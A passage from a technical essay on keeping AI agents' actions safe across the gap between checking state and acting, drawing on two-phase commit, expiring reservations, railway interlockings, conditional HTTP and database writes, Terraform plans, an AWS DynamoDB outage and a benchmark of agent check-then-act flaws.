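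"Heuristic" here means a guess, and the University of Washington lecture slide *Heuristic Commit* calls it one. Wrong guesses must be detected and repaired once the coordinator returns. R\* let operators list blocked transactions and force an outcome. If only the network link had failed, Mohan and colleagues suggested telephoning the coordinator's site to learn the outcome. Database vendors still document how to force an outcome manually, as Progress does for the MarkLogic database in *Understanding Heuristic Completion*, updated in April 2026.

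### Waiting for approval between the phases

Two-phase commit appears to close the approval gap. The agent sends its prepare messages at 10:20, all three companies vote yes, and the reviewer sees a trip that is certain to be available. When the reviewer clicks "approve" at 13:50, the coordinator commits. The protocol allows a coordinator to take three and a half hours to decide.

But the companies have to hold their locks for all of that time, and they can't time out once they have voted yes. The effect on other customers depends on what the locks cover. If the airline keeps a separate record for each seat, the lock takes only that seat off sale. If it keeps a single count of the seats left on the flight, the booking holds an exclusive lock on that count, and the airline can't sell any seat on the flight until the reviewer responds.

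A long wait also undermines the argument that blocking is rare. If companies normally spend a tenth of a second in the prepared state, three and a half hours is 126,000 times as long. A coordinator failure at any point in those hours leaves every participant in doubt. Replicating the coordinator would handle such a failure, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for an absent reviewer.

Some premises can still change. Suppose the traveller's calendar also takes part, but only so the agent can check that the dates are free. Under presumed abort, a participant that has changed nothing can answer the prepare message with a "read" vote, release its locks and drop out. XA has a similar option. Releasing the locks early matters little when the decision follows within milliseconds. But if the commit has to wait for a reviewer, a colleague can add a meeting on those dates at noon, and the trip will still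 commit at 13:50.

The agent could get approval before sending the prepare messages. The locks would be brief, but the hotel might vote no a second after the reviewer approves the trip.

### Reservations that expire

Companies that deal with each other as strangers usually use a looser arrangement, in which the seller sets the item aside for a limited time and the buyer either confirms or lets it go. Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, turned this custom into *Try-Confirm/Cancel*, a protocol for web services. Oracle is among the vendors that support it, and its *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes released items going back into the inventory.

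In the "try" step, the agent asks the airline for a seat and receives a link to a reservation with an expiry time. It does the same with the hotel and the car company. If all three requests succeed, a coordinator sends a confirmation to each link. If one fails, the coordinator cancels the other reservations or lets them expire.

A reservation is a kind of lease, but the airline doesn't have to hold a database lock for as long as it lasts. The airline can run a short transaction that takes one seat off sale and records who has it, then go on selling the other seats. It also checks the expiry time itself and refuses late confirmations, so an agent that stalls for an hour can't take a seat that now belongs to someone else.

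The main difference from two-phase commit is what happens when the coordinator goes silent. A company that has voted yes waits indefinitely, while a company holding a reservation cancels it. Nobody remains blocked, but the trip can now end up half booked. Suppose the flight is reserved until 14:00, the room until 14:15 and the car until 15:00:

| Time | Coordinator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | Receives the reviewer's approval | All three reservations are still valid |
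| 13:51 | Confirms the flight, then crashes | The airline issues the ticket |
| 14:15 | Still down | The hotel releases the room |
| 14:20 | Restarts and confirms the room and the car | The hotel refuses and the car company accepts |

The coordinator logs its confirmations and can safely repeat them, because confirming the same reservation twice has no further effect. But repeating a confirmation can't recover a room whose reservation has expired. In that case, Pardon and Pautasso's coordinator reports a conflict, lists what it could and couldn't confirm, and leaves people to resolve it. For example, the traveller may be able to cancel the flight for a fee. The coordinator can make such conflicts rarer by not starting to confirm when a reservation is close to expiring.

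Pardon and Pautasso call these outcomes heuristic anomalies, borrowing the word "heuristic" from XA. The comparison fits because an expiry date is in effect a heuristic rollback that everyone knows about in advance. The buyer can therefore plan around it, which nobody can do when an operator decides to stop waiting.

The reviewer can decide between the try and the confirmation, as long as the shortest reservation outlasts the wait. In the example, the reviewer has to answer early enough before 14:00 to leave time for sending the confirmations and retrying any that fail. If the answer comes at 14:05, the flight reservation has already expired, and the coordinator should release the room and the car too, even though both are still available. The traveller's calendar still needs a separate check, because reserving a seat doesn't keep the traveller free.

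### Who pays for an unused hold

While a reservation lasts, the seller can't sell the item to anyone else. This costs an airline almost nothing when the flight is half empty. But a hotel that holds its last room for a busy night from 10:20 to 13:50 may turn away a guest at noon and lose the sale if the reservation then lapses. The agent that made the reservation pays nothing, so an agent comparing ten hotels would have good reason to reserve a room at each and let nine of the reservations lapse.

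Sellers can limit this with short expiry times. Pardon and Pautasso also mention charging buyers for longer holds. They recommend telling sellers early when a reservation is no longer needed, but the protocol doesn't depend on this courtesy.

Card authorisations put the burden on the buyer instead. When a hotel or car rental company asks for one, the bank sets aside part of the customer's balance or credit limit until the company collects the money or the authorisation lapses. The company knows it can be paid, but the customer can't spend that money in the meantime.

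Many services don't offer holds, partly because holds can lead to lost sales and abuse. The University of Lugano's *REST/TCC*, slides for a talk on the reservation protocol, lists denial of service as a risk of WS-AT, a standard for transactions between web services that relies on locks. A hostile or careless caller could ask a shop to prepare thousands of orders and never confirm or cancel them. Other actions have no halfway state. A mail server, for example, either delivers a message or doesn't. The paper on Atomix, a transaction system for AI agents, also reports that ordinary web services lack a commit protocol. *Agent libOS* (2026), which proposes a runtime for AI agents, reviews earlier systems and finds that their guarantees about outside effects all depend on specific arrangements, such as a way to compensate for an action or a record that it has already happened. Where a system without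 such arrangements had a proof, the proof didn't cover outside calls.

An agent's own software can hold actions back even if the target system can't. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's steps into one transaction and holds emails and other external effects until it has checked the whole task. This works well for an email confirming the trip, which nobody should receive if the booking fails. It works less well for the flight itself, because the airline hasn't reserved a seat, and the seat may be gone by the time the request is released.

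If the car company is the only one that doesn't take reservations, the agent can still protect the trip by reserving the flight and the room, booking the car outright, and then confirming or cancelling the two reservations depending on whether the car booking succeeded. If the car company's reply is lost, the agent won't know whether to confirm or cancel. If the hotel doesn't take reservations either, the agent has to book either the car or the room first, and it may end up with a car in a city where it can't get a room.

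## Route locking on railways

A train usually needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, so the railway has to reserve the track ahead of it. Pachl (2021), in *Railway Signalling Principles*, attributes the long stopping distance to the low friction between steel wheels and steel rails, which is on average about an eighth of that available to road vehicles. The reservation is much like a database lock, except that a train may weigh hundreds of tonnes and can't abort its movement on request.

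The equipment that enforces route locking is called an *interlocking*. It connects the signals to the *points*, the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another, so that a signal can't show "proceed" for an unsafe route. The first interlockings were mechanical, with levers that physically blocked each other, but almost all new ones are computers.

### From a request to a clear signal

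Transport for NSW's *Signalling Control Systems* (2011), a specification for railways in New South Wales, Australia, describes the steps for setting a route. The signaller presses one button where the route begins and another where it ends. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route is set and that all the points are in the right position or free to move there. It moves and locks the points, then checks that the track is clear of trains. It clears the signal, which gives the driver permission to go, only after these steps are complete. On many railways the track must also be clear for some distance past the next signal, called an *overlap*, in case the driver brakes too late.

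If a conflicting route is already set, the interlocking rejects the request and the signaller has to try again later. A train therefore doesn't hold part of a route while waiting for the rest, as database transactions do when they deadlock. To prevent two trains from meeting head-on on a single track, where one would have to reverse out, the system also locks the whole stretch for one direction before it lets a train in, and keeps every opposing signal at stop.

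The designers of an interlocking can work out all the conflicts between routes in advance, because these stay the same until somebody rebuilds the junction. Pachl tabulates them for a small junction where a single line branches off a double line, with five sets of points and twelve possible routes. A train going straight through on one track locks out seven of the other routes, and a train crossing from that track to the other locks out all eleven. Eswaran and colleagues, by contrast, had to restrict their predicate locks so that a database could tell whether two of them overlapped.

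Many railways check whether a section of track is empty by running a weak electric current through its rails. A train's axles short-circuit the current, and the interlocking treats the section as occupied. A broken wire or a power failure also makes the section register as occupied, so these faults stop trains instead of letting them into an occupied section.

The interlocking also keeps checking the route after locking it. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's standard *Common Signal Design Principles* (2015) requires the interlocking to detect the position of power-operated points in the route before clearing the signal and continuously afterwards. If the detection fails, the signal returns to stop. This re-check supplements the lock and works as long as the train still has room to stop.

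### Taking back permission

A signaller may need to cancel a route because of an emergency or a change of plan. If no train is near, the signal can return to stop and the interlocking can release the route immediately. If a train is close, the driver may be unable to stop before the signal.

A train travelling at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 40 m/s (144 km/h) and 0.7 m/s², that is 1,143 m, and stopping takes 57 seconds. If the signal changes to stop when the train is 800 m away, the train passes it at about 79 km/h even if the driver brakes at once. If the interlocking had released the route as soon as the signal changed, the points could be moving under the train, or another train could be crossing its path.

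*Approach locking* prevents this. The signal goes to stop at once, but the points stay locked and conflicting trains stay out. RISSB's *Signalling Principles* (2025), a draft Australian standard, recommends keeping the points locked until one of these conditions is met:

- The system has proof that no train is approaching.
- There is reasonable assurance that any approaching train has stopped at or before the signal.
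- The train has entered the route, in which case the interlocking holds the route ahead of it as if nobody had cancelled it.

Interlockings commonly use a timer to judge whether the train has stopped. It starts when the signal returns to stop, and the standard times are fairly long:

| Standard | Situation | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| ARTC | Main running signals | 240 seconds |
| ARTC | Main running signals without full train detection on the braking approach | 120 seconds |
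| ARTC | Passing loops longer than 1,500 m | At least 180 seconds |
| ARTC | Ground signals for shunting | 60 seconds, or 30 in some freight yards |
| Transport for NSW | Most signals | 120 seconds |
| Transport for NSW | Ground signals for shunting | 60 seconds |

These are defaults, and ARTC calls for longer times where signals are further apart.

Google's Chubby relied on a similar delay, but a program that stayed frozen long enough could outlast it. A train can't outlast the delay so easily. In the example, a train 1,143 m from the signal stops within 57 seconds if the driver brakes. If the driver doesn't brake, the train reaches the signal in 29 seconds, and the interlocking detects it in the route and keeps the route locked.

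Train detection has to be reliable, because a train passing the signal also releases the approach lock. After a power cut, the sections beyond the signal may appear occupied, as if a train had entered them. Transport for NSW therefore requires a timing relay that stops a power interruption from releasing the lock. Some railways, particularly those that follow German practice, lock the route fully as soon as the signal clears, rather than when a train approaches.

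The same precaution makes sense when a reviewer withdraws an approval. Suppose a lock is keeping other teams from attaching the storage volume, and the reviewer changes their mind at 13:59. If the system releases the lock immediately, another team can attach the volume while the deletion is still under way. The system should cancel the deletion first, and release the lock only after confirming that the deletion has stopped or that its target will reject it.

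### Releasing the track behind the train

The interlocking can release all sections of a route together after the train has left the whole area of points. With *sectional release*, it frees each section as soon as the train's last axle leaves it, so another train can cross behind the first while the first is still moving through the junction.

When a route is released section by section, a section shorter than the distance between two axles could appear empty while a wagon stood across it with no wheels in it. According to Pachl, sections that release separately must therefore be longer than the largest gap between axles, and a section can't release until the one before it has. ARTC also requires the relevant track to show clear for at least one second before points can move, so that a momentary loss of detection doesn't unlock them.

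Within one route, this satisfies the rule of two-phase locking, because the interlocking locks all the sections before it releases any. Over a whole journey, the train breaks the rule by taking new routes after releasing old ones. This is harmless because a train doesn't depend on track it has already left. In the database example, by contrast, the transactions had to leave two records equal, so changes to the first record still mattered after they had moved on to the second.

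When a train stops at the end of its route, the points in the overlap beyond the signal need a different release. They stay locked in case the train slides past the signal, but another train may need them. ARTC's interlockings release them once the train has occupied the last section long enough to be assumed to have stopped. For a section of up to 200 m, designers set this time by calculating how long a train would take to cross the section at 15 km/h and rounding up to the next 15 seconds. For a 200 m section, the result is 48 seconds, rounded up to 60.

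### What it costs to hold the track

Railway planners measure the cost of all this as *blocking time*, the time for which a section belongs to one train and no other train can use it. Pachl counts from the latest moment at which the signal can clear without making the train slow down. The blocking time is the sum of six parts:

*blocking time = route setting + signal sighting + approach + running + clearing + release*

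For example, a 400 m train might travel at 40 m/s through a 2,000 m section. A signal 1,600 m before the section gives the driver the first indication of whether it is free. If that signal showed a warning, the driver would start braking, so the section has to be locked before the train reaches that signal. The second column of times is for the same journey with fixed sections and signals displayed in the driver's cab. The third column also uses cab signals, but replaces the fixed sections with *moving block*, in which the track becomes free continuously behind the train.

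| Part of the blocking time | Trackside signals | Cab signals, fixed sections | Cab signals, moving block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the route | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Sighting the signal | 10 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Approaching the section | 40 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Running through it | 50 s | 50 s | 0 s |
| Clearing it with the whole train | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Releasing it | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 125 s | 104 s | 54 s |

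With trackside signals, the section stays locked for 125 seconds, although the train is in it for only 60. At most 28 trains can pass in an hour. If the lock lasted only while the train was in the section, 60 trains could pass, but drivers would have to approach without knowing whether the section would be free.

Sixty of the extra 65 seconds come before the train arrives. Cab signals shorten this time because the system can use the train's actual braking distance, 1,143 m in this case, instead of the distance between two fixed signals. The driver also doesn't need time to spot a signal beside the track.

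Moving block appears to halve the remaining time, but a railway can get much of that gain by keeping cab signals and shortening the section to 500 m. The total then falls to about 66 seconds, only 12 more than with moving block. Pachl thinks people often overrate moving block for this reason. Moving block also requires each train to keep confirming that it hasn't lost any wagons, and ordinary railways lack a good way of doing this for freight trains.

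### Running on sight

Railways also use re-checking. A driver *running on sight* continuously checks the track ahead and goes slowly enough to stop short of anything visible on it, so nobody has to guarantee that the track is empty.

If the driver can see 100 m ahead and the train brakes at 0.7 m/s², the braking formula gives a maximum safe speed of √(2 × 0.7 × 100) = 11.8 m/s, or 43 km/h, ignoring reaction time. With two seconds to react, the limit drops to 38 km/h. Both limits assume that the obstacle is stationary. If another train is approaching under the same rule, each has only 50 m to stop in, and the limit is 30 km/h even with instant reactions.

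At 11.8 m/s, the front of the train takes 169 seconds to cover the 2,000 m section instead of 50, which is still much better than waiting hours for someone to repair a faulty detector. On some lines, a driver who meets certain signals at stop may halt, confirm the signal is of the right type, and continue on sight. Shunting works similarly. Drivers often have to enter an occupied track, for instance to collect wagons, so a locked empty track would be useless to them.

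ARTC's low-speed signals show that the points are in position, but not that the track is empty. A driver can see a stationary wagon and stop before reaching it, but can't do anything about points that move under the train. If the interlocking can't lock the points after a failure, Pachl says staff must secure them by other means before a train goes over them.

### When a re-check comes too late

A check is useful only if there is still time to act on the result. For a train, the distance to the danger must be at least

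*vt* + *v*²/2*a*,

where *t* is the reaction time. At any greater distance, the driver can respond to a change by stopping. At a shorter distance, the driver may see the danger perfectly well and still hit it, so the conditions have to be held until the train has passed.

A re-check likewise protects an agent's action only while the action can still be stopped. Say an agent is due to delete the storage volume at 14:00 and can cancel the deletion until 13:59:50. If another team attaches the volume at 13:55, a check before 13:59:50 can still save the data. In the last ten seconds, only a lock can protect it. More frequent checks don't help during those seconds, just as better eyesight doesn't shorten a train driver's braking distance.

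The alternative is to make the action easier to stop. Halving a train's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. An agent deleting 500 volumes could check and delete them one at a time instead of sending one bulk request that it can't interrupt. This takes longer, and each deletion still has a short period in which it can't be stopped, but if something changes halfway through, the agent can keep the remaining volumes.

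### Bad Aibling

Equipment breaks down and trains still have to run, so signallers need some way of sending a train past a signal that won't clear. In Germany they can use a substitute signal called *Zs 1*. The danger is that a signal may stay at stop because the equipment is faulty or because another train has the track, and the two can look alike from the control panel. Pachl requires the operator to find out the reason before bypassing anything. (Anyone about to force Terraform to unlock its state has to answer the same question.)

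On the morning of February 9, 2016, two passenger trains travelling in opposite directions were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, on a single-track line in Bavaria. According to System Bahn, a German railway publication, the exit signal at nearby Bad Aibling would not clear for one of them, and the signaller used the substitute signal. A railway employee travelling on that train saw the substitute signal lit at the exit from Bad Aibling and again at the next signal. The trains collided at about 06:47. Eleven people died, and another died two months later.

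The official investigation report, *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, 2018), attributes the collision to several errors by the signaller in handling trains under substitute signals. The interlocking was designed to prevent such a collision. Once a signaller had set a route onto the line in one direction, the interlocking would not accept a route in the other until the first train had left and the line was clear. A substitute signal doesn't need a route, so a signaller could use it to send a train in anyway.

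The investigators also found that incomplete feedback from the interlocking, hard-to-apply rules and inadequate local instructions had contributed. On this stretch, the control panel lacked the usual lamps showing in which direction trains were allowed to use the line. Pachl notes that without such an indication, an operator can't see why a request has failed. Atlantis avoids this problem by linking to the pull request that holds the lock.

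The signaller tried to stop the trains. Fox News (2016) reported Bavaria's interior minister as saying that the first radio warning went to other dispatchers because the signaller pressed the wrong button, and that the second reached the drivers too late. The investigators also concluded that the handling of the emergency call system had affected the collision and its consequences. The line allowed speeds of up to 120 km/h and was designed for a braking distance of 1,000 m, so even a correctly sent warning had to arrive well before the drivers could see each other.

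Overriding a lock is safer if a person makes the check that the lock would have made. According to Pachl, before sending a train past a failed signal on a single line, the operator must confirm that the previous train has left the section with all its vehicles and has a stop signal behind it, that no train is coming the other way, and that the opposing signals are secured at stop. If the operator can't establish whether the previous train is complete, the next one must run on sight.

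An override can be unsafe even when the driver is careful. Many railways detect trains by counting the axles that enter and leave a section. Suppose an operator forgets that a train with 16 axles is standing in a section, assumes the counter is faulty, and resets it to zero. A second 16-axle train then enters on sight and stops behind the first. If the first train leaves, the counter subtracts its 16 axles from those of the second train and shows the section as empty, although the second train is still there. Pachl therefore forbids operators to reset the counter if they can't identify the last train that went through.

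Railways make the manual release of a route harder by delaying it or by recording each use automatically. The delay is the stronger safeguard because it gives an approaching train time to stop, while a record mainly helps people find out afterwards what happened.

### What can get onto the track

The comparison with software is seriously limited because a railway controls nearly everything that can enter its track. Trains can't leave the rails to go around an interlocking, and they can reach a locked route only through points and tracks that the designers know about.

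A stop signal on a side track doesn't protect the main line from a parked wagon that rolls away without a driver. Railways can set points to divert the wagon, or fit a *derailer*, a device that pushes it off the rails before it reaches the main line. Chubby's advisory locks are more like the stop signal, because they stop only programs that check them.

The railway's control is weakest where other people cross the line. A signaller can't lock road users out of a level crossing the way they can lock out a train, so the railway has to rely on warnings and barriers. Most of an agent's surroundings are more like the crossing, because people and other programs can change them despite the agent's lock. A train's safe passage also depends on little more than an empty track and points that stay where they are, whereas some of the conditions an agent relies on, such as a colleague's plans, can't be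 locked.

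## Making the re-check and the action one step

Re-checking and then acting in a separate step shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Even the fastest check shows the storage volume as it was when the cloud provider sent its reply. The agent must then receive that reply and send a deletion request, and the volume can change before the deletion takes effect.

A *conditional write* is a request that the target carries out only if a stated version or condition still holds. The target tests the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between. For the deletion, the agent sends the condition with the request, and the provider tests it as it deletes.

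Processors have an instruction called *compare-and-swap* that checks a value and changes it in one step. A program supplies a memory location, the value it expects to find there, and a new value. The processor stores the new value only if the expected one is still there, and nothing else can change the location between the check and the write. Locks depend on operations of this kind. The social network Mastodon, for example, takes a lock with a command that creates a record in Redis only if no record of that name exists. *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* (2025), a study of popular web applications, compares this command to compare-and-swap. If Mastodon checked for the record and then created it in a separate step, two programs could both find it missing and both take the lock.

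### The deletion as a conditional request

Web services can offer conditional writes through HTTP, the protocol behind websites and most cloud tools. When a client reads something, the server can include an *ETag*, a label for the version it returned. The client can later send that label back in an `If-Match` header, so that the server makes the change only if the label still matches the current version. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding and colleagues, 2022) prescribes the error code 412, "Precondition Failed", for when it no longer matches.

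Say the cloud provider gives each volume a version number that goes up with every change, including an attachment. The agent reads version 41 at 10:00, and its software stores that number with the proposal. At 14:00 the software sends:

```
DELETE /volumes/vol-7 HTTP/1.1
If-Match: "41"
```

| Time | Nobody changes the volume | Another team attaches it at noon |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads version 41 | The agent reads version 41 |
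| 12:00 | The version stays at 41 | The attachment raises the version to 42 |
| 13:50 | The reviewer approves | The reviewer approves |
| 14:00 | The versions match, so the server deletes the volume and answers 204, "No Content" | The versions differ, so the server keeps the volume and answers 412 |

If the attachment and the deletion arrive at the same instant, the server processes one of them first. If the attachment goes first, the version is 42 and the deletion fails. If the deletion goes first, the attachment fails because the volume is gone, and the other team finds out before writing any data there.

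The version number has to come from the reading on which the approval was based. If the software fetched the latest version at 13:59 and sent `If-Match: "42"`, the server would find a match and delete the other team's data. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026), a proposal for web services that people and agents edit together, requires the client to send the version on which it based the change. The client doesn't need to read the resource again just before writing.

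A lost reply can make a success look like a failure. Suppose the server deletes the volume but the connection drops before the 204 arrives. The software sends the request again, and the condition fails because version 41 no longer exists. Fielding and colleagues let a server skip the 412 if it can tell that the same change has already succeeded. Not every server can tell, so after a retry the software should check what happened to the volume before reporting that someone else interfered.

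A server may also ignore the condition. RFC 9110 says that a server "must" evaluate `If-Match` before acting, but Thomson (2025) explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that this applies only to servers that choose to support the header, and that most resources don't. A server without support treats the request above as an ordinary deletion. Developers can test for this by sending a deletion request with the wrong version number for a disposable volume and checking whether the volume survives.

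Jurkovikj's proposal would have servers advertise their support and return the code 428, "Precondition Required", when a request has no condition. An agent then couldn't skip the check by leaving out the header. The proposal also requires that nothing else, including background jobs, data migrations and administrators' tools, can alter the resource between the comparison and the change. If a nightly job can attach volumes without raising the version number, the agent's request will still match version 41.

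### Conditional writes in a database

In a database, the condition can go into the command that makes the change:

```
DELETE FROM volumes
WHERE id = 'vol-7' AND version = 41;
```

The database reports how many rows it deleted. One row means the condition held, and zero means it didn't. The program has to check this number, because the database doesn't treat deleting zero rows as an error.

Some frameworks write such conditions automatically. In Active Record, which connects Ruby applications to their databases, a developer adds a column called `lock_version`. According to *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions*, the framework then adds the version check to each update and increments the version in the same statement.

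The command could instead test the attachment, with `attached_to IS NULL` in place of the version number. The deletion would then go ahead if a colleague had only relabelled the volume. But if the other team attaches the volume at noon, writes its data and detaches it at 13:30, the volume is unattached at 14:00, just as it was at 10:00, and the database deletes it with the data on it. Programmers call this the *ABA problem*, because a value goes from A to B and back to A.

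Sometimes it does no harm. The forum software Discourse checks for conflicting edits by comparing the current text of a post with the text the user started from. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Hoc Transactions through the Looking Glass*, the longer version of the same study of web applications, point out that if somebody changes the post and then restores it, the user's edit can safely go ahead. (Choosing what to test is a large subject of its own, which the next section covers.)

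### Read, validate, write

A version number on the volume protects only the volume. Agents often rely on things they don't intend to change, and those can change too. *Optimistic concurrency control* deals with this by letting transactions run without locks and testing at the end whether anything they read has changed. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, divided each transaction into three phases:

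1. In the read phase, the transaction reads whatever it likes, but writes only to private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the database checks whether other transactions have changed anything in its read set.
3. In the write phase, the database replaces the originals with the private copies. If validation failed, it discards the copies and the transaction starts again.

Whenever a transaction finishes writing, the database adds one to a counter and records what that transaction wrote. If the counter stood at 500 when a transaction started and at 503 when it finished reading, the database compares that transaction's read set with the writes of transactions 501, 502 and 503, and validation fails if there is any overlap.

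Validation and writing have to happen in one step. Suppose one agent wants to delete a storage volume because it has a backup, and another wants to delete the backup because the volume exists. Each agent reads both records. If both validate before either writes, both pass, and they delete the only two copies of the data.

Kung and Robinson prevent this by putting validation and writing in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that only one transaction can run at a time. The first agent validates, deletes the volume and raises the counter. When the second agent validates, the database finds the volume in both the first agent's writes and the second agent's read set, so validation fails and the backup isn't deleted. An `If-Match` header on each deletion wouldn't have helped, because neither the volume nor the backup would have changed before it was deleted.

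A critical section is a lock, but it is held only briefly. In their main example, inserting entries into a large index, Kung and Robinson expected the read phase to take orders of magnitude longer than the validation and write phases. A transaction can shorten the lock further by doing most of its validation before entering the critical section, then checking only the transactions that have finished since.

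Two of Kung and Robinson's practical measures would cause trouble for an agent that waits hours for a reviewer. A database can't store every past write forever, so they keep only the most recent ones and fail any transaction that started too long ago to check. On a busy database, a four-hour-old proposal could fail this way even if nothing it relied on had changed. Version numbers avoid the problem because the check needs only each record's current version number.

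The other measure addresses *starvation*, in which a transaction keeps failing validation and never finishes. Kung and Robinson rerun the transaction while it holds the critical section from start to finish, which locks the whole database against writing. That may be tolerable for a transaction lasting milliseconds, but an agent would block every other writer for the twenty minutes it spends reasoning. Kung and Robinson noted the symmetry with locking, where the main problem is deadlock and the solution is to abort a transaction and restart it.

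They recommended their method for systems where conflicts are rare. For an index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, they calculated that one insertion would force a simultaneous one to restart less than 0.07% of the time. Each insertion reads only a few pages. An agent that searches a whole code repository has a much larger read set and a long read phase, so it should expect more conflicts.

### Terraform's saved plans

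Terraform refuses outdated saved plans in a similar way. The details come from a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum. Each version of the state file contains a *lineage*, an identifier that stays the same across versions, and a *serial*, a number that goes up with each version. A saved plan contains the lineage and serial of the state it was based on. When someone applies the plan, Terraform compares these with the latest state's lineage and serial, and stops unless both match.

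If the agent's plan to delete the volume has serial 87 and a colleague applies another change at noon, the record's serial rises to 88, so Terraform rejects the agent's plan at 14:00. If state locking is on, no other Terraform run can change the record during the apply.

But the serial covers everything in the state file, so the colleague's change may have had nothing to do with the volume. In another forum thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user with a plan a few days old asked what had changed. The answer was that Terraform can't compare two plans directly, and that its staleness test is just a low-level check for an identical state. The user could save the old plan and a fresh one as text and compare the files.

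The test doesn't check the volume itself, so it misses any change made outside Terraform. If the other team attaches the volume with Amazon's command-line tool, the serial stays at 87, the plan passes, and Terraform deletes the volume.

A new plan checks the real infrastructure. According to HashiCorp's support pages, since version 0.15.4 Terraform has also listed the resources that changed outside its control. From version 1.2.0, according to IBM's support site, the list includes only changes related to what Terraform proposes to modify. A team could make a new plan just before 14:00 and compare it with the approved one, which would reveal the attachment if Terraform tracks attachments for that volume. But this check would still be separate from the action, so it would miss an attachment made in the seconds between them.

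### The condition missing from Amazon's DNS updates

In the DynamoDB outage of October 2025, a program called an Enactor overwrote a new plan with an old one because its check had gone out of date. Details from a talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, show that Amazon's software was already using conditional writes, but with the wrong condition. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

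Three Enactors in different data centres did the same work, so updates could continue if one failed. They took turns using a lock stored in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. The lock was a text record containing the holder's name and an expiry time. Each update was a batch of changes that took effect as a whole or not at all. The batch first deleted the lock record, specifying the exact contents the Enactor expected, then created it again with a new time. If another Enactor had taken the lock, the contents didn't match, so the deletion and the whole batch failed.

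Howard used made-up plan numbers to explain what went wrong:

| Step | Event | Plan in force at the main regional address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow Enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the one in force | An earlier plan |
| 2 | It fails to get the lock several times in a row and waits longer between attempts, while the others install newer plans | Rising |
| 3 | Another Enactor finishes installing plan 145 and starts deleting very old plans | 145 or later |
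| 4 | The slow Enactor gets the lock and installs plan 110 | 110 |
| 5 | The clean-up deletes plan 110 | None |

At step 4, the slow Enactor held the lock, so its batch met the condition and went through. It had compared the plans only once, in step 1, before it started on the list of addresses. Each address had its own lock, and holding the one at the main address only kept other Enactors from writing there at that moment, so the comparison could already be out of date.

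A condition on the plan number would have blocked the write. Amazon could have kept a second text record at each address containing the number of the plan in force. Before each update, an Enactor would read this number and stop if it was higher than its own. Otherwise, its batch would include instructions to delete the record with that exact number and add one with its own number. With 145 in the record, the slow Enactor would have stopped. If it had read the record just before plan 145 arrived, the batch would have failed because the record it was trying to delete, with the older number, no longer existed.

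The plan number would then work as a fencing token. Operators who want to bring back an old plan could reissue its contents under a new number.

The clean-up also needed a condition, that no address was using the plan it was about to delete. With that condition alone, the old plan would still have gone into force, but it would have stayed until an Enactor installed a newer one, instead of being deleted. The designers had allowed for a slightly older plan to return briefly, but had not expected one so old that the clean-up would delete it at once.

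Repair took longer because another rule in the same batches required each update to save the plan it replaced, so that operators could return to it. With no plan in force, there was nothing to save, so every later update failed and engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

AWS switched off the automation worldwide. It promised to fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans, but did not describe the new checks. Howard said the fix was in every region by October 28. He also said that ordinary tests might run a million times without producing this sequence, so the team built a mathematical model of the system. Using the model, they found that the original design was correct but the code had diverged from it over the years.

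### Why TOCTOU-Bench's countermeasures did so little

Agents could also avoid the gap if their tools combined the check with the action. Lilienthal and Hong tested this and two other countermeasures, first separately and then together, on the 66 tasks of their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench. They used GPT-4o, which was already over a year old at the time.

The first measure rewrote the user's request to steer the agent away from plans with a gap between check and use. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The researchers suggest the effect was small because their tasks were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools. Another possible explanation is that the rewriting instructions let the agent confirm the state immediately before acting if no single safe step is available. An agent that does this still checks in one call and acts in another, which the benchmark counts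 as vulnerable.

The second was a monitor that checked for risky pairs of tool calls. GPT-4o labelled each possible pair in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the sequences the agent planned. Descriptions alone don't show whether a task depends on an earlier reading. For example, reading a calendar and then sending a message is risky if the message announces a free slot, but harmless if it has nothing to do with the calendar.

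The third measure replaced the risky pairs with fused tools that make both calls without returning to the model in between. Together, the three measures cut the average time between the calls by about 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tools atomic, but they aren't atomic in the database sense, because each tool still sends two requests and another program can change the calendar between them. To close the remaining gap, the calendar service itself would have to accept a conditional write.

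Fusing, the third measure, could help only with pairs that the monitor had labelled as risky, so the monitor's misses limited it too. Together, the three measures reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to about five out of 66 tasks.

The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which would be 83% of the tasks. It may count only the cases the monitor detected, since 12% of the tasks and 14% of the 55 plans are both about eight. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs. The study is more convincing on timing because it directly measured how much of the gap came from the model's reasoning between calls.

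### Locks and checks that programmers write themselves

Developers who write their own check or lock for an agent's tools may well get it wrong, as web developers often have. *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* examines eight leading open-source web applications, including Mastodon, Discourse and several online shops, and finds 91 places where developers coordinated database operations in their own code instead of leaving the job to the database. Of these, 53 had faults, and 28 of the faulty ones could cause serious harm such as overcharging customers. The researchers reproduced every fault, and developers have acknowledged 33 of the faulty cases.

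Wang and colleagues give the figures for each method:

| Method | Cases | Faulty lock, or check separate from the write |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 65 | 36 |
| Checks written by hand | 16 | 11 |
| Checks generated by a framework | 10 | 0 |

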